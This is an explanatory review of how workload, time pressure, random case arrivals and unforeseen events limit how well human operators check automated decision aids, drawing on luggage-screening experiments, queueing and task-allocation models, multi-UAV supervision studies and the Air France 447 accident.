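# How Workload and Time Pressure Limit Information Gathering When People Decide with Automation

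## Operators, automated advice and the choice to check it

A decision aid is an automated system that gives a diagnosis or a recommendation and leaves the final decision to a person. Pathologists, pilots, control-room staff and airport security screeners work with such aids. They can examine the evidence themselves before deciding, or act on the aid's output without checking it. Examining the evidence takes time, and random arrivals, unforeseen events and competing tasks can reduce the time available.

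Luggage screening is a convenient case because each decision is small and separate. A screener looks at an X-ray image of a bag and either clears it or sends it to a second search. Schwaninger (2005), in *Increasing Efficiency in Airport Security Screening*, reports that average inspections often last only 3 to 5 seconds when passenger flow is high. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, built a laboratory version of the job for novices. Each bag came with a countdown of 5 or 10 seconds. In half of the trials, an aid showed a red signal for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", without marking any place in the image. In every block of 60 bags, 30 contained a gun or a knife. The aid signalled red for 29 of those 30 and for 8 of the 30 harmless bags.

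The screener is the operator, the person who supervises or uses an automated system and is responsible for the decision. The aid's reliability, r, is the share of cases it gets right, here 51 of 60, or 0.85. Reliance means acting on the automation's output, or leaving it in control, without a full independent check. Information gathering means looking at evidence other than the recommendation before deciding, and verification is information gathering done to test the recommendation. A screener who sees green and clears the bag at once is relying on the aid, while one who sees green and still examines the image is verifying its recommendation.

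Overreliance is following automation when it is wrong, for example by clearing the one bag that held a weapon but got a green signal. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring automation when it is right. Many researchers call these misuse and disuse. Some also use a narrower term, compliance, for responses to alarms. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, define it as the share of alarms, true or false, for which the operator also reports a target.

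Overreliance and compliance describe what an operator decided but not how. A screener who wrongly clears a bag on the automation's recommendation may have studied the whole image and failed to recognise the knife, or may never have looked. Rieger and colleagues measured the search directly by greying out the image and letting participants uncover it with the mouse, one small window at a time. The area uncovered showed how much of the image each participant had searched.

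### Time pressure as a ratio

Time pressure is the condition in which the time a task needs approaches or exceeds the time available for it. The usual measure is a ratio:

$$\text{time ratio} = \frac{\text{time required}}{\text{time available}}$$

If a proper inspection takes 12 seconds and the screener has 8, the ratio of time needed to time available is 12/8 = 1.5. When the ratio is above 1, the operator can't finish the task as planned. Hendy, Liao and Milgram (1997), in *Combining time and intensity effects*, built a model of human information processing on this ratio and tested it against data from a simulated air traffic control task. In the model, the ratio determines both how much workload people report and how well they perform.

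Dahn, Hendy and Cain, in *Evaluating Operator Loading During System Design*, build the idea into a simulator that recalculates the ratio as the work proceeds, dividing the processing time a task still needs by the time left before its deadline. A single calculation at the start does not show that a task already short of time gets tighter even while the operator works on it without a pause. If the screener has 12 seconds of work and 8 seconds to do it in, the ratio starts at 1.5. After 4 seconds of steady work, 8 seconds of work and 4 seconds of time remain, so the ratio has risen to 2. With 8 seconds of work and 12 seconds available, it starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.5 over the same 4 seconds. An interruption can tighten even a task that starts with time to spare. If a colleague takes up the first 4 of those 12 seconds, the ratio rises from 0.67 to 1 before the inspection has begun.

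The job often sets the time available, but the time required depends on how much evidence the operator thinks is enough. In the model that Dahn and colleagues use, decision time grows linearly with the amount of information a person processes, so an operator who has 8 seconds for a 12-second inspection can bring the ratio of time required to time available back to 1 by looking at two thirds of the bag. A person in a hurry who has no aid can only search less or search faster. An aid adds the option of accepting its recommendation without searching. If reading the signal and pressing a key takes 1 second, the ratio for this option is 1/8.

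Some recommendations also take longer to check than others. In a common model of visual search, the self-terminating model, people examine one item after another and stop when they find the target. They can therefore stop once they find a weapon, but must examine everything to establish that there is none. In the mouse-window task, sixteen placements of the window would cover the image, and the 5-second condition left 4.8 seconds after a first glimpse of the whole bag. If each placement takes half a second and the order is random, a full search takes 8 seconds, but finding a weapon that is there takes 8.5 placements on average, or about 4.3 seconds. The 5-second limit would then leave enough time, on average, to confirm a correct "threat", but never enough to confirm a "no threat". People will find the weapon sooner if the first glimpse guides them to the right corner. Some aids, like the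 explosives detector that Huegli and colleagues simulated, draw a frame around the suspicious area. These aids widen the gap because the frame shows people where to look when there is an alarm, but they get no such help when there is none.

### Workload

Workload can be defined as the demand that all current tasks together make on the operator's limited time and attention. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed more than 500 articles and found no universally accepted definition. *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature* gives several, including the portion of a person's processing capacity that a system requires, and the difference between the capacity a task requires and the capacity available at the time. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe the prevailing theory that people have separate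 pools of resources for seeing and hearing, and for spatial and verbal material. If so, a spoken question should disturb a visual search less than a second screen would.

One of the three main ways researchers measure workload is by performance, often on a secondary task. The operator gives priority to the main job while also doing something minor, such as responding to a tone. Slower or missed responses indicate that the main job leaves less spare capacity. Researchers can also use a second task to add load. In an experiment in *Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in Novel Task Performance*, participants diverted simulated trains for ten minutes, then did so for another ten while filling in a paper sheet, and rated their workload after each period.

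They gave those ratings on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA's Ames Research Center first developed for aviation. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, one's own performance, effort and frustration. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* describes two ways to score it. The raw score is the average of the six ratings, while the weighted score also uses people's judgments of how much each scale contributed to their workload. Temporal demand is close to a rating of felt time pressure, so the total score includes some time pressure, and readers can't separate the two when a study reports only the total.

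The remaining measures of workload are physiological. *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017) reports that people blink less under higher load on visually demanding tasks. However, blink counts correlated with all six scales of the TLX questionnaire in a tracking task, only with mental demand in a combined monitoring and resource-management task, and with none of the scales in a communications task. Two studies that both report "high workload" may therefore have measured different things.

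Workload can be high while time pressure is low, and vice versa. A screener with no queue may need 40 seconds of hard concentration to check a densely packed bag with an unfamiliar device inside, but if two minutes are available, the ratio of time required to time available is only 0.33. At a deserted checkpoint, a screener might see one bag every five minutes on a display that goes dark after 3 seconds, when a proper look takes 6. The ratio is then 2 for every bag, even though the screener has very little work over the shift.

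Dahn and colleagues would disagree with part of this, because they claim that every factor that affects workload can be reduced to its effect on the time ratio. The claim is plausible for continuous work, where harder material takes longer to process and so raises the ratio. There is also some practical support for using the ratio as an index. *Operator work load* tested three measures on a large interactive computer system and found two of them significant and easy to use. These were operators' ratings of time stress and the ratio of time required to time allowed for each subtask. However, the ratio can be a useful index without capturing everything that makes up workload. The screener with the packed bag, for example, is working hard even though the ratio is 0.33.

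### Four ways to run short of time

An experimenter or employer can put an operator under time pressure by limiting how long the evidence is visible, setting a deadline for the response, demanding a quota over many cases, or letting cases arrive quickly. All four can produce the same average time per case, but they take away different options from the operator.

The X-ray Object Recognition Test that Schwaninger describes shows each bag for 4 seconds, to simulate high passenger flow. The image then disappears and the candidate decides. Thinking longer can still help at that point, but the candidate cannot look at the image again. In a task like this, if an aid's recommendation stays on the screen after the image disappears, it may be the only thing left to consult.

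Under a response deadline, people can see the evidence until their time to answer runs out. Huegli and colleagues report that many airports allow 15 seconds per image. The rule for unanswered images determines which errors slow searches produce. Rieger and colleagues told participants that no response would count as "no threat", so a slow search of a bag containing a threat ended as a miss, even if the participant had begun to suspect it. A rule that sent every undecided bag to a second search would instead turn slow searches of harmless bags into false alarms.

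A quota leaves the operator free to move time between cases. A screener who must check 60 bags in ten minutes has an average of 10 seconds per bag, but can spend 30 seconds on each of ten difficult bags and 6 seconds on each of the other fifty. An aid may help with this if the screener spends the saved seconds on bags where the aid's signal disagrees with their own first impression. A 10-second deadline on every bag prevents this. Experiments with fixed deadlines may therefore overstate the harm done by a quota that allows the same average time per case.

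When bags arrive quickly, passengers have to wait. Their waiting sets no time limit for any single bag, and the screener decides how long to delay them. Zhou notes that traffic at subway stations is so heavy that screening has to be both quick and accurate. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, suggest that screeners who face impatient passengers can feel urged to hurry. They measured task load at an airport as the number of bags a screener analysed in a day divided by the time spent screening. This measure is practical but ambiguous, because a screener who chooses to work fast also gets through more bags per minute. Arrivals are also uneven, so a manageable average can hide periods when several bags wait at once.

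### Sensitivity and criterion

If an operator screening bags in a hurry misses more weapons, they may have seen less or become less willing to say "threat". Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each bag produces some amount of evidence for a threat. Bags that contain a threat produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies enough that the distributions for bags with and without a threat overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between these distributions, and the criterion is the amount of evidence the operator needs to say "threat".

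Sensitivity and the criterion are both calculated from the hit rate H, the share of threat-containing bags that the operator calls threats, and the false alarm rate FA, the share of harmless bags that the operator calls threats. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(FA), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A common measure of the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]. It is zero when the operator leans neither way, positive when the operator is reluctant to say "threat" and negative when the operator says it readily. The first three rows of the table are invented, and the other two contain values calculated with these formulas for the aids in the two screening experiments.

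| Who decides | Hits | False alarms | Share correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener with enough time | 27 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 85% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Hurried screener, criterion shifted | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 85% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Hurried screener, sensitivity lower | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 80% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Aid of Rieger and colleagues | 29 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 85% | 2.46 | −0.61 |
| Aid of Huegli and colleagues | 48 of 64 | 32 of 470 | 91% | 2.16 | +0.41 |

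The two hurried screeners each find 24 weapons, compared with 27 for the unhurried one. One has become more cautious about raising an alarm, which an instruction or a change in incentives might reverse, but the other has lost information that no instruction will restore. We can tell them apart only by their false alarms, which field data often don't include. Latscha and colleagues found slightly more hits in a quiet remote room than beside the checkpoint. They thought a shift in the screeners' criterion for raising an alarm was a likely reason, but couldn't confirm it because the airport's system had not recorded false alarms.

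The last two rows show why r alone is a poor description of an aid. The explosives detector is right more often than the other aid, 91% against 85%, although its sensitivity is lower. Its reliability is higher because only 12% of its images contained a bomb and it rarely raises an alarm. If half the bags held a bomb, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a reliability of 84%. If only 12% of the other aid's cases were positive, its reliability would drop to 76%. The designer's choice of criterion also determines which kind of error reaches the operator. An aid that alarms readily produces many false alarms to check, whereas one that rarely alarms leaves its misses among the green signals, where checking takes longest.

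### From lost time to missed errors

The case for worrying about hurried operators is an argument in five steps:

1. Checking an aid's output takes time.
2. Demand from other cases and tasks reduces the time available for checking.
3. Operators then check less.
4. Operators who check less follow the aid more.
5. More of the aid's errors therefore pass into the final decisions.

Workload and time pressure do not always limit how well operators check automated advice. Extra time for checking may help little. Schwaninger trained 72 people to recognise bombs in X-ray images, and detection was similar whether the test images stayed up for 4 seconds or 8. A heavier workload may also displace tasks other than the check. In Dahn and colleagues' simulation, operators take the highest-priority tasks first and tend to finish what they have nearly completed, so they skip the check only if it ranks below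 their other work. People with less time may also examine the information faster, at least up to a point.

Checking an automated aid less does not necessarily mean following it more. A hurried screener may skip the check and rely on a first impression of the bag. Huegli and colleagues describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which operators who have met many false alarms often start to ignore alarms altogether. These operators neither check the aid nor follow it. Experiments can test whether time pressure makes people rely more on the aid or on their own first impression.

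Even where the whole chain holds, aided accuracy, the accuracy of the operator's final decisions with the aid available, need not fall. People who work with an aid often do worse than the aid would do alone, as Rieger and Manzey (2020) note. With the aid that makes nine errors in 60 bags, an operator who has enough time might correct six of the errors and wrongly overrule five of the 51 correct recommendations. That gives 52 right decisions, one more than the aid alone. A hurried operator might correct only three errors and wrongly overrule seven correct recommendations, which gives 47. The hurried operator would do better to follow the aid every time and get 51 right, although all nine of its errors would then stand. Eight of those errors would be harmless bags sent to a second search, and the ninth would be a gun or a knife let through.

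## How random arrivals shorten the time for each decision

An operator can have enough time on average but too little for much of a shift, because cases arrive at uneven intervals. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to calculate this effect. In its simplest models, a single server, here the operator, handles cases one at a time in order of arrival. If λ cases arrive per minute and each takes s minutes on average, the operator is busy for a fraction λs of the time, called the utilisation.

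Utilisation has to stay below 1. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI output, states a similar limit for organisations. The number of outputs to review, multiplied by the time each review needs, must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Otherwise they have to spend less time on each output or leave some unreviewed. The paper gives the example of patent examiners, who search less and grant more patents after promotions that cut their hours for each application, and those patents are less valid on average. But cases can still be left waiting even when reviewers are well within the limit.

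### Queues that form with time to spare

Suppose that a case is equally likely to arrive at any moment, whenever the last one came, and that decision times follow an exponential distribution. With a mean of 1 minute, 63% of decisions then take less than a minute and 5% take more than three. The mean time a case waits before the operator starts on it is

$$W = \frac{\lambda s^2}{1-\lambda s}$$

On average, λs/(1 − λs) cases are ahead of a new one, counting the one in progress, and each takes the operator another s minutes. At 0.8 cases a minute and 1 minute per decision, 0.8/0.2 = 4 cases are ahead, so the average wait is 4 minutes. The table gives the mean wait at three arrival rates when decisions take 1 minute on average. Its last column gives the mean decision time that would keep the mean wait at 1 minute when both arrivals and decision times are random.

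| Cases per minute | Utilisation | Wait, random arrivals and task times | Wait, random arrivals, fixed task times | Wait, even arrivals, fixed task times | Decision time for a 1-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 min | 0.5 min | 0 | 60 s |
| 0.8 | 80% | 4 min | 2 min | 0 | 43 s |
| 0.9 | 90% | 9 min | 4.5 min | 0 | 40 s |

*Task Allocation Policies for State Dependent Queues* (Siew, 2011) describes the queue with even arrivals and fixed task times as the most elementary model. At 0.9 cases a minute, a case comes every 67 seconds, and an operator who takes exactly 60 seconds finishes each one before the next arrives, so no case waits. With random arrivals, the operator is still idle 10% of the time but can't use that time on cases that arrive later in a cluster, so all of the waiting is due to randomness.

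This example has no set deadline, but an operator who wants to keep the mean wait at 1 minute has to decide each case in 40 seconds when 0.9 cases arrive per minute. If a proper check takes 60 seconds, the ratio of time required to time available is 1.5, even though an operator who takes 40 seconds per case is idle 40% of the time.

Each extra second of checking lengthens the wait more when the operator is busier. At 0.5 cases a minute, spending 3 more seconds on every decision adds about 10 seconds to the mean wait. At 0.9 cases a minute, the same 3 seconds double the mean wait from 9 minutes to 18. These are long-run averages, so a short rush may end before waits grow that long. Passengers who arrive by the busload, however, are more clustered than the formula assumes, which makes waits longer.

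### Checks of uneven length

Waits also depend on how much task times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the general formula for random arrivals,

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot s$$

where ρ is the utilisation and c² is the variance of the task times divided by the square of their mean. For fixed task times c² is 0, and for exponential ones it is 1, which gives the simpler formula above.

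They apply it to people who review drafts written by generative AI. In their example, doing a task by hand takes 1 hour with little variation (c² = 0.10). Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes the review and comes back later as extra work. With this extra work included, the mean time per task is 51 minutes and c² is 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI drafts, so an aid that reduces the average time per task can still leave the reviewer with a longer queue. AI drafts shorten the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, because the manual queue is then so long that the saving in average time matters more than the added variation.

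Bartolucci and Vivo also work out which drafts a reviewer should check if the aim is to minimise the combined cost of errors and delay. The reviewer estimates from a quick look the probability that a draft contains an error, and checks it only if that probability exceeds

$$\pi^{*} = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

Here θ is the cost of the delay that extra reviewing time imposes on the rest of the queue, κ measures how quickly review removes errors, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ, which raises the threshold. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, so more drafts need review. Utilisation rises from 50% to 62%, and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. A reviewer would check a draft with a 20% chance of error in the calmer setting but not in the busier one, even though the busier one contains more errors.

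They offer this as an explanation, requiring no cognitive bias, for why people check less under load. It rests on a calculation rather than observations of reviewers. It also assumes that a quick look yields a usable estimate of the risk, which may not hold when wrong advice is plausible enough to look safe.

### Waiting times with several vehicles

When one person supervises several unmanned vehicles, a vehicle can wait even though the operator is not busy with another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, started from an existing estimate of the number of vehicles one operator can handle, called fan-out:

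$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. If each vehicle can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one operator can manage an estimated 6 vehicles.

The estimate assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three waits. Interaction wait is the time a vehicle spends in trouble while the operator works out what is wrong, chooses a solution and enters it. Queue wait is the time it spends while the operator deals with another vehicle. The wait from loss of situation awareness lasts as long as the operator hasn't noticed that the vehicle needs attention. Interaction wait is already part of IT, so they add the other two, together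 WT:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

With 3 minutes of such waiting in the example, the estimate drops from 6 vehicles to 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by asking 12 people, nine with piloting experience, to supervise four simulated aircraft on a bombing mission. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. Interaction waits averaged 81.5 seconds and queue waits averaged 35.0 seconds. Waits from loss of situation awareness, when the operator hadn't noticed a problem, averaged 263.7 seconds. They made up 63% of all waiting in the 7-event session and 72% in the 13-event session. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits in the fan-out formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator.

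A queueing model that counted only the 35 seconds would therefore miss most of the delay. However, the 263.7 seconds may include time that operators spent thinking about a problem. The software recorded a loss of awareness when a vehicle had a problem and the operator was inactive, and it could not distinguish inactivity from thinking without touching the mouse. Only three people used each version of the software, so differences between versions are uncertain.

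One version of the software searched the schedule for periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, and recommended moving a target's time to spread the work. Participants became absorbed in following up these recommendations. Their queue waits were as long as those of people who had only a text table. In the harder session, they also lost track of the aircraft for longer than people whose software acted on its own unless they vetoed it.

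Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once utilisation passed 70%. The formula for W rises smoothly through that point, where the mean wait is 2.3 times the decision time, so the drop in performance may come from the operator instead. Siew's thesis builds on the Yerkes–Dodson law, an empirical rule that people perform worst when they have recently had either too little or too much to do. In Siew's illustrative curve, decisions are fastest when a running measure of recent utilisation is 0.58, and take about twice as long at 0.9. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) also lets service time depend on the operator's cognitive state. If operators slow down like this, a backlog can make itself grow by removing their breaks, which slows them down.

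Some organisations plan to share the vehicles among several people. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) describes teams of m remote pilots who jointly manage N aircraft. Sharing helps with random arrivals because a case waits only when everyone is busy. If two operators are each 80% busy and take 1 minute per case, the mean wait is 1.8 minutes with one shared queue, compared with 4 minutes with separate queues. But pilots who share aircraft have to switch between them, which may add to the waits that come from not knowing what each aircraft is doing.

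### Dividing a fixed amount of time

Faced with more tasks than time, an operator can shorten every decision or give up on some tasks entirely. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, worked out which is better for N identical tasks and a total time T. Let f(t) be the probability of a correct decision after t seconds. They assume that f is S-shaped, so that the first seconds achieve little, the next ones a lot, and later ones little again. A correct decision earns one point and a wrong one nothing. The best plan then gives equal time to m of the tasks and none to the rest, with m chosen to maximise

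$$m \cdot f\!\left(\frac{T}{m}\right)$$

Suppose two tasks, A and B, have each received a few seconds, not yet enough to reach the steep part of the curve. Moving a second from A to B brings B closer to the steep part and hurts A very little, so it is best to keep moving time until A has none. Among tasks past the steep part, another second does more for the task with less time, so their times should be equal.

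In Srivastava and colleagues' numerical examples, f(t) = 1/(1 + e^−(t−5)). The operator is right 12% of the time after 3 seconds, 50% after 5 and 88% after 7. For ten tasks, the theorem gives these plans:

| Total time T | Tasks attempted, m | Time for each | Correct decisions | Correct if all ten get equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 9 | 6.7 s | 7.57 | 7.31 |
| 40 s | 6 | 6.7 s | 5.05 | 2.69 |
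| 30 s | 4 | 7.5 s | 3.70 | 1.19 |

As time runs short, the operator should drop tasks and keep the time for each remaining one about the same, because the number of correct decisions per second of work, f(t)/t, peaks when each task gets about 6.75 seconds. With 60 seconds available, dropping a task and hurrying all ten give nearly the same result. With 40 seconds, hurrying all ten loses almost half of the correct decisions.

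All of these results depend on the S-shape. Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018), in *Scheduling a Human Channel*, study curves on which every extra second is worth less than the one before, such as 1 − e^(−at), and find that the operator should then process all the tasks. When they also cap the operator's recent utilisation, the best plan is to work without a break until reaching the cap, and then to alternate work and rest. An S-shape seems more natural when an operator must read a file before having any opinion about it, while diminishing returns from the start seem more natural when a glance at a picture already gives a fair first guess.

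### When tasks keep arriving

Srivastava and colleagues next assume that every waiting task loses value at a rate c per second, so each second spent on the current task reduces total value by c multiplied by the number of tasks still pending, including the current one. With ten tasks, the same f and c = 0.02, the operator should drop the first four tasks at once under their formula, because any time spent on a task at that stage would lose more value through delay than it gained. The fifth task gets 6.8 seconds, and the time rises with each task to 8.9 seconds for the last, when nothing else is waiting.

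If new tasks also arrive at random at a rate λ, about λt of them arrive during a decision that takes t seconds. Each waits an average of t/2 seconds for that decision to end, so at a penalty of c per second, they add cλt²/2 to the total penalty for delay. In an S-shaped task, the best time per task shrinks gradually as the arrival rate or the penalty for delay rises, then drops suddenly to zero at a critical value. An operator who follows the best plan therefore does not go through a stage of very short, nearly useless checks. If returns diminished from the start, the best time would shrink to zero without a jump.

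Srivastava and colleagues conclude that tasks should ideally arrive just as the operator finishes the previous one. For c = 0.01, this is about one task every 8.9 seconds. Their calculation uses the expected queue length, which leaves out part of the effect of randomness. If tasks arrive at random at that average rate and the operator spends 8.9 seconds on each, utilisation is 100% and the queue keeps growing. The operator would have to drop tasks or shorten decisions whenever a cluster arrived, so in practice the rate should be lower.

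### Adding an aid

In these models an unattended task earns practically nothing. With an aid, the operator can accept its advice on such a task and will often be right. The following extension is an illustration and not part of Srivastava and colleagues' work. Suppose an aid with reliability r = 0.9 advises on all ten tasks, and the operator accepts the advice on every task left unchecked. On a checked task, the operator sets the advice aside and decides from the evidence, with accuracy f(t). The expected number of correct decisions is

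$$m \cdot f\!\left(\frac{T}{m}\right) + 0.9\,(10-m)$$

With 60 seconds, the best plan is to check six of the ten tasks for 10 seconds each, which gives 9.56 correct decisions. With 40 seconds, it is to check four tasks for 10 seconds each, which gives 9.37. Accepting all the advice would give 9.00 in either case. Checks have to be longer than in the model without an aid because the advice is already right 90% of the time, and a check of less than 7.2 seconds makes the decision worse on average. An operator who divides the 40 seconds equally over all ten tasks and trusts the results over the advice gets only 2.69 right.

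When the time falls from 60 to 40 seconds, an operator following the best plan relies on the aid for six tasks instead of four. The average number of aid errors that go unchecked rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in every ten tasks. Both changes occur without any lapse of attention or misplaced trust, so heavier reliance under time pressure does not by itself show that an operator is making a mistake.

These numbers depend on what a check does. An operator might instead use it only to look for errors in the advice, and never reject advice that is right. Accuracy on a checked task is then 0.9 + 0.1·f(t), so even a short check never lowers it. The best numbers of tasks to check are then nine and six again, the same as without an aid. Real operators probably fall between these cases, since they use the advice as evidence but sometimes wrongly overrule it.

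An operator with an aid can also make more correct decisions by leaving some tasks unchecked when returns diminish from the start. Suppose f(t) = 1 − e^(−t/2), for which Bastopcu and Ulukus's result implies that the operator should process every task. Ten checks of 4 seconds each give 8.65 correct decisions, while five checks of 8 seconds each and five accepted recommendations give 9.41.

The illustration also assumes that the tasks are identical and that the operator has no clue to which advice is wrong. Suppose instead the operator knows that the aid is right 99% of the time on five of the tasks and 81% on the other five, so r still averages 0.9. With the original S-shaped f and 40 seconds, the best plan is to check four of the five less reliable tasks. This raises the result from 9.37 to 9.73, which is better than the result for 60 seconds without the clue. The benefit disappears if the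 aid reports the same confidence for every task, and it becomes a loss if the aid reports the highest confidence where it is wrong.

Tasks can also differ in difficulty and importance. In *Adaptive Attention Allocation in Human-Robot Systems*, Srivastava, Surana and Bullo give each task its own accuracy curve and weight, and let the operator's speed depend on recent utilisation. The best time to spend then varies by task. It may be best to spend longer on a difficult task than on an easy one, or to skip the difficult task if the same time would be enough to decide two others. The paper also covers tasks that the operator must process, which leave less time for the optional ones. For example, a screener can't skip a bag that nobody else will check.

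### Models as guides

These calculations suggest that a computer could show operators where to spend their time. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, tested the idea in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. An operator had 8 minutes to send robots into a building, collect as many of 22 objects as possible and bring the robots out. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots left inside.

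A first study with 16 participants showed that operators needed help. Scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight. Anyone with eight robots could have left some idle, but only three people did. The others tended to send too many in and spent the last minute trying to get them out.

Crandall and colleagues used the data to build a simulation with random variation in how robots and operators behave, then searched for the best order for attending to the robots in each minute. The simulation predicted that operators with eight robots would score nearly 3 points more by following this order. Twelve new participants then ran the mission in three modes. In Manual mode they chose the robots themselves, in Guided mode the computer highlighted its suggestions, and in Auto mode it selected the next robot.

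The predictions were wrong at first because a computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive. This cut the time for a visual search task, in which the operator located a city on a map, from 20 to 15 seconds and raised scores well above the forecast. After Crandall and colleagues corrected for this, the model still predicted too many objects collected and less than half the number of robots actually lost. People in Auto mode took 1.6 seconds longer with each robot than in the first study, partly because they had not chosen the robot and had to work out what it was doing. The predictions matched the results when the model used the observed times, but nobody could have known those times before the experiment.

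Crandall and colleagues conclude that in settings with random variation, such models should guide operators rather than dictate to them. Eight of the 12 participants liked Guided mode best and eight liked Auto mode least, although participants reported a lower workload in Auto mode. In Guided mode, their choices matched the computer's suggestions about 60% of the time, compared with 50% in Manual mode, where they saw no suggestions. Some said the highlighting drew their attention to robots they would have missed.

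Scores did not differ significantly between guidance and dictation, so the experiment doesn't show that guidance leads to better results. The main argument for guidance is that the model's predictions failed easily, and an operator who can refuse a suggestion can limit the damage when the model is wrong. The plan in the ten-task example is also sensitive to small errors. If every decision takes one second longer than the planner believes, the 40-second plan of six tasks yields 3.96 correct decisions without an aid, while attempting five would have yielded 4.40.

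## How unforeseen events use up the time for gathering information

The queueing formulas treat arrivals as random but assume that the planner knows how often cases arrive and how long they take. An organisation can use those two numbers to decide how much time to reserve. Suppose a control room gets two pump alarms per shift on average, at random moments, and each takes 5 minutes. If the operators keep 25 minutes free, they can handle up to five alarms, which is enough in 98% of shifts.

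An unforeseen event is one that neither the operator's training nor the automation's design provided for, so the operator has no prepared response. The formula cannot include such an event because nobody knows its rate or duration. Handling it takes time from the operator's other work, including checking automated advice.

Some events are hard to place on either side of this line. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost its airspeed readings when its speed probes iced up. It crashed into the Atlantic about four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report by BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, all three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. In the simulator, the readings disagreed but no warnings appeared. On the flight,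 the autopilot disconnected and a series of fault messages followed, none of which mentioned unreliable airspeed. The crew never called for the procedure they had practised, and BEA thinks the difference in symptoms may explain why.

The aircraft's designers had also planned for this fault. The flight computers monitored for icing of several probes at once and responded by switching to a more basic control mode, but didn't display the reason. The event was therefore foreseen by the definition above. But a procedure saves time only if the symptoms remind the operator of it, and BEA notes that faulty speed readings can take too many forms for training to cover them all. A more useful test is whether the operator can go straight from the symptoms to a prepared response. When the operator has to diagnose the problem first, a known fault in an unfamiliar combination can take as long to handle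 as a new one.

### From noticing to acting

To deal with an event, the operator has to notice it, regain an understanding of the system's state, diagnose the cause, choose a response and carry it out. This table uses invented times to show where an unforeseen event adds time.

| Step | Practised fault | Unforeseen event |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | 2 s | 10 s |
| Recover an understanding of the state | 3 s | 15 s |
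| Diagnose the cause | 2 s | 40 s |
| Choose a response | 1 s | 10 s |
| Act | 7 s | 10 s |
| Total | 15 s | 85 s |

Diagnosis takes the most extra time because an unfamiliar fault, unlike a practised one, has no signature the operator knows, so the operator needs evidence to decide between several possible explanations. If the chosen response doesn't work, the operator has to diagnose the fault again with less time left.

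The time available depends on how long the disturbed process stays safe. If it stays safe for 60 seconds, the ratio of time required to time available is 15/60 = 0.25 for the practised fault and 85/60 = 1.4 for the unforeseen one. If it stays safe for only 40 seconds, the ratio for the unforeseen event rises to 2.1. A hasty first action can make the disturbance worse and leave even less time. A screener who sees a strange object can usually stop the belt, but a pilot can't stop the aircraft. The danger comes from a long diagnosis combined with a fast process, since some unforeseen events, such as a slow leak, leave hours for diagnosis.

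### Out of the loop

Automation can slow the first steps. Operators who supervise a process without controlling it are "out of the loop". Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, explains why such operators cope badly when the automation fails. They look less often at a process that has been running reliably, so they may notice the fault late. They know less about the current state of the process because people remember their own actions better than actions they only watched. They may also have lost the manual skill that the automation replaced.

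If an unforeseen event falls outside what the automated aid was designed to handle, the aid may give wrong advice or none. The operator then cannot save time by accepting a recommendation, and these are also the events that take longest to check independently.

Wickens describes an experiment in which people controlled a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a line showing the recommended path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After hours of practice with correct guidance and six trials without a fault, the coordinates were wrong on the seventh, so the line ran into a table. The hazard warning failed too. More automation had improved speed and accuracy in the routine trials, but the autopilot group handled the failure worst. People who had only the line kept much of the routine benefit and handled the failure little worse than the manual group. Handing over the movement itself seems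 to have hurt people more than having guidance did.

In a second experiment, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have steered one aircraft towards another. The controllers resolved far fewer conflicts at this first failure than when the aid was right. Performance dropped much less among the half who had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes from the side. The others had to work out the aircraft's vertical positions from a radar view that showed the traffic from above. The extra display probably helped by making the recommendation quicker to check.

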